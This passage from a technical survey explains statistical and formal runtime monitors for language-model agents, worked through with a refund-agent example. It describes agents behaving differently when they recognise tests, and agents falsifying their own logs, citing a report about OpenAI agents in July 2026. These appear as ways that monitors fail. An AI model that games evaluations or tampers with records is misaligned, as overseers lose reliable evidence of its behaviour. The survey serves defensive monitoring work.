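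An online model can follow changes in the agent's behaviour, but its first estimates are poor. For example, if a tool has run once in some state and failed, the observed failure rate is 100%. AgentGuard is a proof of concept in which developers define the states by hand, and Koohestani gives no error bound for the estimates.

Its successor, *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), learns the states from logs. It builds a decision tree from variables such as the number of files written, choosing the questions whose answers best predict the agent's next tool. The model checker then computes the highest probability of success, P_max(success), and the lowest probability of failure, P_min(failure), over all possible choices of tools.

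Both of these are best cases. Suppose the refund agent has opened an order without a login and can call either the identity check or an unguarded refund tool. The identity check avoids the violation, so P_min(failure) may be 0, even if the agent usually calls the refund tool. For a safety alarm, P_max(failure) would be the cautious choice, because it is an upper bound for any policy that chooses among the recorded tools. It is 1 in this example. Like the automata extracted from a scaffold, this worst case leaves the model's choices free.

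### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without modelling the agent. The operator gives each of k past runs a score, such as the error of some prediction, and sorts the scores. Let C be the score at position ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ from the bottom. The next run's score is at most C with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes only that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the runs is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the k + 1 scores.

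*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies this to requirements with deadlines. Suppose a refund has to settle within 48 hours, and a program predicts that it will take 30. The operator knows how much later than predicted each of 99 past refunds settled. With δ = 0.05, C is the 95th smallest of these delays. If C is 12 hours, the new refund settles within 42 hours with a probability of at least 95%, and the monitor can report that the refund will meet the deadline. If the predictions are poor, C is large and the monitor can rarely report this, but the guarantee still holds. The method doesn't apply to R2, which has no deadline.

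The 95% is an average over runs. If nine refunds in ten are domestic and the bound holds for 99% of the domestic ones, it could hold for only 59% of international refunds and still reach 95% overall. A customer waiting for an international refund would then get much less assurance than the verdict suggests.

The guarantee also covers only one prediction. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's steps depend on earlier ones, so applying the method separately at each step gives no guarantee for the whole run. If each of twenty steps has a 5% risk of a wrong prediction, the risk of at least one wrong prediction in the run could be as high as 100%.

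*ConfGuard* (2026) avoids this by treating each whole run as one data point, so the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way. It monitors an agent that plans machine maintenance and keeps the expected rate of nuisance alarms per run at or below a value ρ that the operator chooses. This requires at least 1/ρ − 1 past runs, or 19 for a rate of 5%. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a similar threshold to limit false alarms in robots' successful runs.

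A limit on false alarms doesn't limit missed failures, since a monitor that never raises an alarm meets it. *ConfGuard* therefore separately shows that a sensor attack that the monitor misses can shift the agent's prediction only by a limited amount.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) describes a guaranteed limit on how often a run contains at least one step where the correct answer lies outside a predicted set. The operator can't observe this error rate because nobody knows the correct answers during the run. The operator can observe how often the predicted set doesn't narrow the answer to a single option, and escalate those cases to a person, but the escalation rate generally differs from the error rate.

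| Method | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Counting clean runs | An upper limit on the violation rate, with 95% confidence | Independent runs under unchanged conditions, and no missed violations |
| ProbGuard | P_safe is within ε of the truth with confidence 1 − δ | Suitable predicates and many more than 30 runs |
| AgentGuard | No stated error bound | States that developers define by hand |
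| Lindemann and colleagues' monitor | The run meets a deadline with a probability of at least 1 − δ, on average over runs | Independent past runs from the same distribution |
| *ConfGuard* | A limit on the expected rate of nuisance alarms | Whole runs that are exchangeable |

### When the next run differs from the recorded ones

All of these methods treat the next run as drawn from the same source as the recorded ones. A language-model agent can break this assumption in several ways.

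The first concerns memory. The model chooses its next action from the whole prompt, which contains the run so far. A chain whose states were entire prompts would capture this, but almost every prompt would occur only once, so nobody could estimate the transitions. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, derive automata for common agent designs using a theory that accounts for memory limits. Predicates keep far less information than the prompt. Suppose the refund agent breaks R1 only if the customer has claimed to be a supervisor. The state "order open, no login" mixes these runs with ordinary ones, and the monitor reports 0.857 for all of them. That is too pessimistic for most customers and far too optimistic for those who claim to be supervisors. Recording more runs doesn't help, because the estimate converges on the average over both kinds of run.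 Wang, Poskitt and colleagues name this as a primary threat to their method and note that the PAC bound doesn't cover it.

Learned predicates can fail in the same way. Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues tested TriCEGAR on an agent that reads and writes files, with 1,000 normal runs and 1,000 runs with planted anomalies. The monitor detected runs with an unusual length or ratio of reads to writes, but it also raised many false alarms about the ratio. They suspect that some of the learned states were too general. A predicate that helps predict the next tool may also be irrelevant to the run's safety.

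Transitions missing from the recorded runs cause different errors in different systems. TriCEGAR treats them as absent, so it can't predict a failure that has never happened. ProbGuard's smoothing gives them a small probability, but only if the expert has marked them as possible. If the expert wrongly rules out a refund request before login, the chain will never predict one, however many runs the operator adds. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) analyse the neural policy itself instead of recorded runs, and derive upper and lower limits on its probability of becoming unsafe. Koohestani considers exhaustive verification computationally infeasible for large language models.

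Deployment conditions also change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists reasons why exchangeability is hard to justify: new prompts, users who adapt to earlier answers, changing sources of information, feedback from tools and model updates. After an update, the 1,016 clean runs are evidence about a model that is no longer in use.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee to changed conditions, provided that the operator knows an upper limit s on the change. If the change is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the old and new probability of any event, the paper's formulas simplify to replacing 1 − δ with 1 − δ + s, so the monitor needs a higher and more cautious threshold C. With δ = 0.05, the minimum number of past runs rises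 from 19 without a change to 33 for s = 0.02 and 99 for s = 0.04. For s = 0.05 or more, no number is enough. The limit on the violation rate that comes from counting clean runs is just as sensitive, and a change of s = 0.01 raises it from 0.29% to 1.29%, or about 130 violations in 10,000 runs.

An engineer in a robotics laboratory may be able to estimate s by comparing the simulator with the real robot. The operator of a new language model would have to run it to find out how much it differs from the old version, and could then use those runs directly for calibration.

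The average violation rate in past runs doesn't predict the rate under attack. If one kind of message in 300 leads to a violation, an ordinary customer rarely sends it, but an attacker who has found it can send only that kind. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that adversarial social pressure on a model can break a conformal guarantee.

An agent may also behave differently under test, because current language models can sometimes recognise that a prompt comes from an evaluation. If the refund agent recognises all 1,016 test runs and behaves well because of it, the limit of 0.29% applies only to runs that look like tests. Records of real service are better evidence, but they don't cover conditions that haven't occurred yet, such as a much larger refund. When such a condition occurs, many copies of the agent may fail together because they share the same weights, so the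 30 violations in 10,000 runs might all happen on the same day.

The monitor itself can change the agent's behaviour. ProbGuard learns its chain from runs without interventions. Once it adds a warning to the prompt, the agent is in a situation missing from those runs, and P_safe no longer describes its future behaviour. The threshold of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that 90% of monitored runs stay safe. With re-prompting, 14.07% of them were unsafe. This measured rate is a better basis for an assumption about the monitored agent, but the operator has to measure it again after any change to the warnings. A monitor could also adjust its estimates as conditions drift, but it would first have to detect the drift.

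### Statistics about single components

Statistics are easier to justify for a component with a narrow task than for the whole agent. For R3, the operator could install two detectors that search outgoing messages for personal data and each miss 1% of leaks. Their failures may not be independent, as with the sandbox's safeguards. If both miss the same leaks, 1% of leaks still get through.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to compute an upper limit on the probability of a policy violation that holds however the detectors' errors are correlated. For the two detectors, that limit is 1%. The limit is only as reliable as the error rates used to compute it. If the agent paraphrases or encodes an address, a detector may miss far more than the 1% measured on ordinary messages.

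For R2, the operator can collect statistics about the payment service, which doesn't read prompts and doesn't change when the operator switches to a new model. A_D is the assumption that refunds settle within D events or never. If none of 1,016 past refunds settled late, then with 95% confidence, at most 0.29% of refunds violate A_D.

A "violated" verdict can be much less than 99.71% reliable, because the monitor gives it only for overdue refunds, which are a small and unusual group. If 0.1% of all refunds never settle and 0.29% settle late, about three quarters of the overdue refunds will still settle, and the verdict will be wrong for each of them. To know how far to trust the verdict, the operator has to count how many overdue refunds settled later.

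## How can a monitor notice that its assumption has failed?

Counting late refunds shows how often an assumption about the payment service fails across many runs. A monitor also needs to detect when an assumption fails in the current run, because every verdict that relies on it may then be wrong.

A monitor can often detect a failed assumption with information it already keeps. When the events no longer fit any of the system states it has been tracking, its verdict becomes out-of-model.

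### A settlement after the lock

In the refund agent's scaffold, no *done* should follow once a second request has locked the ticket. Suppose the refund tool doesn't wait for a payout in progress, and the first refund is already on its way to the payment service when the second request arrives. For R2, which requires every refund to settle, the monitor then goes through these steps:

| Event | Possible scaffold state | Can the run still satisfy R2? | Can it still violate R2? | Verdict |
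|---|---|---|---|---|
| *auth* | No refund pending | yes | yes | undecided |
| *req* | Refund pending | yes | yes | undecided |
| *other* | Refund pending | yes | yes | undecided |
| *req* | Locked | no | yes | violated |
| *done* | none | no | no | out-of-model |

The verdict "violated" follows from the assumption. The late *done* then answers both requests, which shows that the lock didn't work as assumed and that R2 can still hold.

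In the algorithm of Cimatti and colleagues, the out-of-model verdict is permanent, because an empty set of states has no successors. To make sure their tests reached this verdict, they ran random traces against the assumption that a signal switches on at most four times, which is contradicted when the signal switches on a fifth time.

An out-of-model verdict doesn't show what failed. In the scaffold's automaton, *done* can't occur unless a refund is pending, so a log that records one settlement twice contradicts the automaton even if the lock works. Events logged in the wrong order have the same effect. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* mentions that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order. If the refund agent's log turned *req, done, req* into *req, req, done*, the monitor would report that the lock was broken, even though the lock had never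 been needed.

### Which failures a monitor can detect

The monitor reports out-of-model only when the events so far begin no trace in the assumption A. It therefore misses a failure if every finite beginning of the real run also begins some trace in A. The runs with this property form the closure of A:

cl(A) = {σ ∈ Σ^ω : every finite beginning of σ is in Pref(A)}.

The failures that the monitor can never detect are the runs in cl(A) but not in A.

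If cl(A) = A, then A is a safety property, which means that every run outside A has a finite part that fits no trace in A. A verdict based on such an assumption can be wrong only if the run lies outside A, so the monitor eventually detects every wrong verdict, provided that the record is correct. The lock automaton, A_jam (a second request jams the payment service) and A_D (refunds settle within D events or never) are all safety properties. But detection may be late. The monitor notices that A_D has failed only when an overdue refund settles, which could be months after the verdict.

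Assumptions at the other extreme can still come true after any finite trace, so no events can ever contradict them. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) gives their standard name, liveness properties. The condition that a plan's loops finish, which an engineer may have to add before checking a CaMeL plan, is a liveness property because a loop that has run a million times may still stop.

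Suppose the payment provider promises that once a customer has authenticated, every later refund request will eventually settle:

A_pay = G(auth → G(req → F done)).

At the start, R2 is undecided, because a customer who never authenticates might have an unsettled request. If the first event is *auth*, every trace that fits the promise satisfies R2, and the monitor reports "satisfied". Then the agent requests a refund, the provider goes out of business, and the trace continues with *other* forever. The run violates R2, but a *done* could still follow after any number of events, so the monitor never reports out-of-model and the wrong verdict stands. The usual warning sign, a verdict before the first event, is also missing.

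Adding a deadline to the assumption would let the monitor detect a failure. If refunds must settle within D events of the request, the monitor can detect a violation after D events. The stricter assumption is also easier to violate, and a single slow refund would then make the operator lose a true verdict.

Of the three constructions by Henzinger and Saraç that make any requirement monitorable, two always produce liveness properties. If an operator takes an assumption from either of these, no later event can show that the assumption behind a verdict was false. The third construction can produce assumptions whose failure a monitor can detect in some runs but not in others. In the reboot example, the assumption was that a request comes, and that it comes before any acknowledgement. An early acknowledgement violates this at once. A run with neither event also violates it, but the monitor can't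 detect this because a request could still come. This undetected failure is harmless because a run without requests has no unacknowledged requests, so the verdict "satisfied" after a reboot is still correct.

In *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026) propose a score for assumptions of the form "this event keeps happening forever". The score starts at 1. Whenever the event fails to occur, the monitor multiplies the score by 1 − α. Whenever it occurs, the monitor resets the score to 1 and multiplies α by a constant below 1, so the score falls more slowly the next time the event fails to occur. They prove that the score converges to 1 if the event keeps happening with bounded gaps, and to 0 if it stops.

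Suppose the event is *done*, and both α and the constant start at one half. After five settlements, the score falls below one half only after 45 events without a *done*, and after ten settlements, only after about 1,420. So the better the service's record, the longer the monitor takes to react when the service fails. The score also can't prove anything, because the result assumes that gaps have some unknown maximum length, and no finite trace can refute that assumption either.

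A monitor cannot detect failures that are missing from the record, such as an unlogged leak, whatever form the assumption takes. If the record loses the late *done* in the table above, the result stays "violated" permanently. An agent that can falsify its record, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, can cause this deliberately.

### Checking the assumptions behind a proof

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, used the same model of an agent's surroundings to verify the agent and then to monitor those surroundings. Their agent was a cruise control that perceived whether accelerating was safe, whether the car had reached the speed limit, and whether the driver was braking or accelerating. When any combination of these could occur at any time, the model checker explored 949 states in about 20 minutes. Assuming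 that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals reduced this to 355 states and less than 5 minutes.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the agent so that it couldn't override the driver. The requirement was, roughly, that an unsafe car eventually becomes safe or brakes. This now fails in general, because a driver who keeps accelerating prevents the car from braking, but it still holds under the assumption that the driver doesn't accelerate in unsafe conditions. In a motorway simulation, the monitor logged an error identifying the broken constraint as soon as the driver accelerated in unsafe conditions. A single observation was enough because the constraint concerns only what is true at one moment. But that acceleration could also cause a crash, so an immediate alarm may still come too late. Ferrando and colleagues suggest using the monitor during testing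 as well, so that developers can correct the assumption and verify the agent again before anybody relies on it.

Other assumptions concern quantities that sensors measure only roughly, so a monitor can at best estimate whether they hold. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes such estimates for a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline under the control of a neural network. The vehicle should stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. The proof of this assumes that the vehicle's position and heading lie in the region the verification covered, and that it responds to commands as its model predicts.

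Each assumption has its own monitor. The first simulates many possible positions, weights them by how well they fit the sonar readings, and reports the share of the weight inside the verified region. The second tests whether the last four observations fit the model. Ruchkin and colleagues adjusted both monitors on recorded runs, so that an assumption reported with 80% confidence should hold about 80% of the time, and then combined the two confidences in several ways.

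They tested this in 194 runs, with a 33% chance that a fin would get stuck and break the second assumption. When at least one assumption failed, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time, so such a failure was a good predictor of danger. In the table, the first number is the probability that a randomly chosen safe moment gets a higher confidence than an unsafe one (guessing would give 0.5). The calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual frequency of safety.

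| Monitor | Safe ranked above unsafe | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Position and heading only | 0.796 | 0.111 |
| Response to commands only | 0.659 | 0.239 |
| Product of the two | 0.821 | 0.107 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.829 | 0.079 |
| Bayesian estimate from both | 0.917 | 0.140 |

The product improved only slightly on the position monitor alone. The Bayesian estimate ranked moments much better but, like the regression, it needs data from runs that used both monitors together. At some confidence levels, the product overstated safety by an average of 18 percentage points. A more cautious calibration removed this overconfidence but nearly tripled the calibration error, to 0.31.

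Multiplying confidences also treats the assumptions as independent, which matters more as their number grows. With ten assumptions at 90% each, the product is 35%, but the probability that all ten hold could be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

A failed assumption matters only if something currently depends on it. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, lists six assumptions for a version of the vehicle that also avoids obstacles. While the vehicle detects no obstacle, a missed obstacle matters but errors in measuring the distance to one do not. Once it has detected an obstacle, a false detection matters instead of a missed one. (The paper's printed formula swaps the assumptions about missed and false detections, but its explanation is correct.) Similarly, a faulty lock in the refund agent is harmless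 on any ticket that gets only one request.

### Testing a learned model for drift

A single event cannot refute a learned model, such as ProbGuard's Markov chain, if the model gives that event a nonzero probability. A monitor can detect the model's failure from such events only when many of them, taken together, are too unlikely under the model.

If a monitor uses a standard significance test to compare recent runs with old ones after every new run, it will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing has changed, because the test is designed for a single use (Farran, 2026, *When Your Model Stops Working*). *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect on streams of scores from language models that judge other models' answers. A test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation, raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

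Sequential tests avoid this. Suppose the refund agent has so far opened an order before the customer logged in 40% of the time, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 60%. The monitor starts with a score of 1. After each run, it multiplies the score by the probability of the outcome at the new rate, divided by its probability at the old rate. The factor is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 if the order came first and 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67 if the login did. As long as the old rate holds, the expected factor is

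0.4 · 1.5 + 0.6 · 0.67 ≈ 1,

so the score doesn't grow on average. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. An alarm at 20 therefore carries a 5% risk of a false alarm over the whole life of the service, however often the operator checks. If the rate has been 60% from the start, the alarm comes after about 40 runs.

In practice the new rate is unknown, so Farran and others average over many alternatives. The sequential test in *Who Drifted* raised false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams. It detected 97% of the changes in one dataset and 83–100% in the other, depending on the change. An older method with a similar false-alarm rate detected the subtlest change in only 8% and 40% of cases.

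The simple score reacts slowly if the change comes late. While nothing has changed, it shrinks by about 8% per run, so after 1,000 normal runs it would need roughly another 1,000 runs to recover. A method called CUSUM prevents this by never letting the score fall below its starting value. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) uses CUSUM to check a Markov chain and notes that a higher alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones.

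A chain's states also limit what the test can detect. According to the same paper, the test misses a change within a single state until that change affects the transitions. If customers start requesting refunds of $5,000 instead of $50 but log in as often as before, the refund agent's chain looks the same.

Such a test can work even if the real process is not a Markov chain. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) tests a model's predicted transitions directly and allows the real system to depend on its whole history, as a language model does. Its test detected mismatches substantially sooner than earlier monitors. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) shows that the observations don't have to be independent, using a change in a two-state chain as an example.

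The test above is still slow to detect an increase in rare violations. If the rate of R1 violations rises from 0.1% to 1%, the test needs at least 213 runs on average to reach 20, and the agent breaks R1 about twice in that time. An attacker who needs only one success won't cause a drift. For attackers who adapt over many episodes, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that the excess of unsafe outcomes before an alarm grows roughly no faster than the square root of the number of episodes.

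An alarm doesn't show what caused it either. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* lists possible causes, from new prompts to model updates.

### What to do after a failure

The operator first has to withdraw every verdict that relied on the failed assumption and check what people did because of those verdicts. In the first example, if a member of staff paid the customer by hand after the verdict "violated", the late *done* means that the customer has been paid twice. Verdicts that need no assumption remain valid. For example, R1, which forbids refund requests before authentication, was satisfied at the first *auth*, whatever happened to the lock.

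The monitor can then continue under a weaker assumption. It has to evaluate the whole trace again, because the old assumption leaves no state to resume from. The operator also needs a reason to believe the new assumption. Adding the surprising trace to the old assumption always makes it fit, but doesn't explain why the trace occurred. If an engineer reads the code and finds that a payout in progress can still settle after the lock, the automaton needs one more transition, a single *done* from the locked state. Under this assumption, the same trace gets the verdict "satisfied", because the refund has arrived and a locked ticket accepts no further requests.

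If no weaker assumption supports the verdicts the operator needs, it may be safer to stop the agent. Ferrando and colleagues recommend handing control to a person or a failsafe system. Stopping the refund agent prevents new requests but doesn't settle open ones. If the record itself is suspect, a weaker assumption about the agent doesn't help, since the monitor would check it against the same record. The agent must then be unable to interfere with whatever stops it.

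Engineers can also prepare the fallback in advance. *Hope for the best, prepare for the worst* generates an operating strategy from several models of a system, each with its own assumptions and risks. *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior* (Ciolek, D'Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) pairs different sets of assumptions with different goals. Krishna and colleagues compute a strategy for every subset of the assumptions. In one of their examples, a vacuum-cleaning robot should keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. If some doors stay shut, the robot gradually switches to the strategy for the remaining rooms. In tests, the method settled on the right subset within a few hundred steps. The method assumes that the robot's surroundings don't react to it in a hostile way, and an operator can't expect that of an attacker.

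### A monitor with layers of assumptions

These designs choose the system's next action, but the same idea also works for verdicts. The layered monitor described here is derived from the definitions and has not been tested experimentally.

The operator orders the available beliefs from the best supported to the least, and each layer adds one belief to the layer before:

Σ^ω = A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ … ⊇ Aₙ.

A separate monitor runs for each layer. If the events so far contradict one layer, they also contradict every stronger one, because a stronger layer contains no additional traces. If the monitor for one layer reaches a verdict on the requirement, the monitor for every stronger layer that still fits the events reaches the same verdict, because the stronger layer allows no additional continuations. Two layers' monitors therefore never reach opposite verdicts, whereas monitors with incompatible assumptions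 can. The system can issue a single verdict and label it with the weakest assumption that supports it.

For the refund agent, A₁ could be the lock in the scaffold's code, and A₂ could add the belief that refunds settle within three events or never:

| Event | No assumption | Lock | Lock and payment times | Verdict on R2, with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *auth* | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
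| *req* | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| *other* | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| *other* | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| *other* | undecided | undecided | violated | violated, if the lock works and the payment times are right |
| *req* | undecided | violated | violated | violated, if the lock works |
| *done* | undecided | out-of-model | out-of-model | undecided |

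The second request makes the verdict safer, because the verdict no longer depends on the assumed payment times. The late *done* then contradicts the lock assumption, so the verdict no longer holds. If the *done* had come in place of the second request, it would have contradicted only the payment times, and the monitor would have kept the lock assumption for the rest of the run. The operator can decide in advance what each failure triggers, for example a longer wait before staff pay by hand if the payment times are wrong, and a halt to all refunds if the lock assumption is wrong.

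If an assumption A can fail without being detected, the operator can add its closure cl(A) as a separate layer. If the record is correct, a wrong verdict labelled cl(A) will eventually be detected, whereas an error in a verdict that only A supports may never be. The closure of the provider's promise A_pay is Σ^ω, which rules nothing out, so under it R2 is undecided after *auth*. The operator would therefore see from the label that the verdict "satisfied" depends entirely on a promise that the monitor can't check.

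When an operator can't rank two beliefs A and B, they can run a monitor for each at the same time. If the monitors give opposite verdicts, at least one of the beliefs is false, even if the events so far fit each of them separately. This is because if both beliefs were true, the real run would belong to both A and B, and it would have to both satisfy and violate the requirement.
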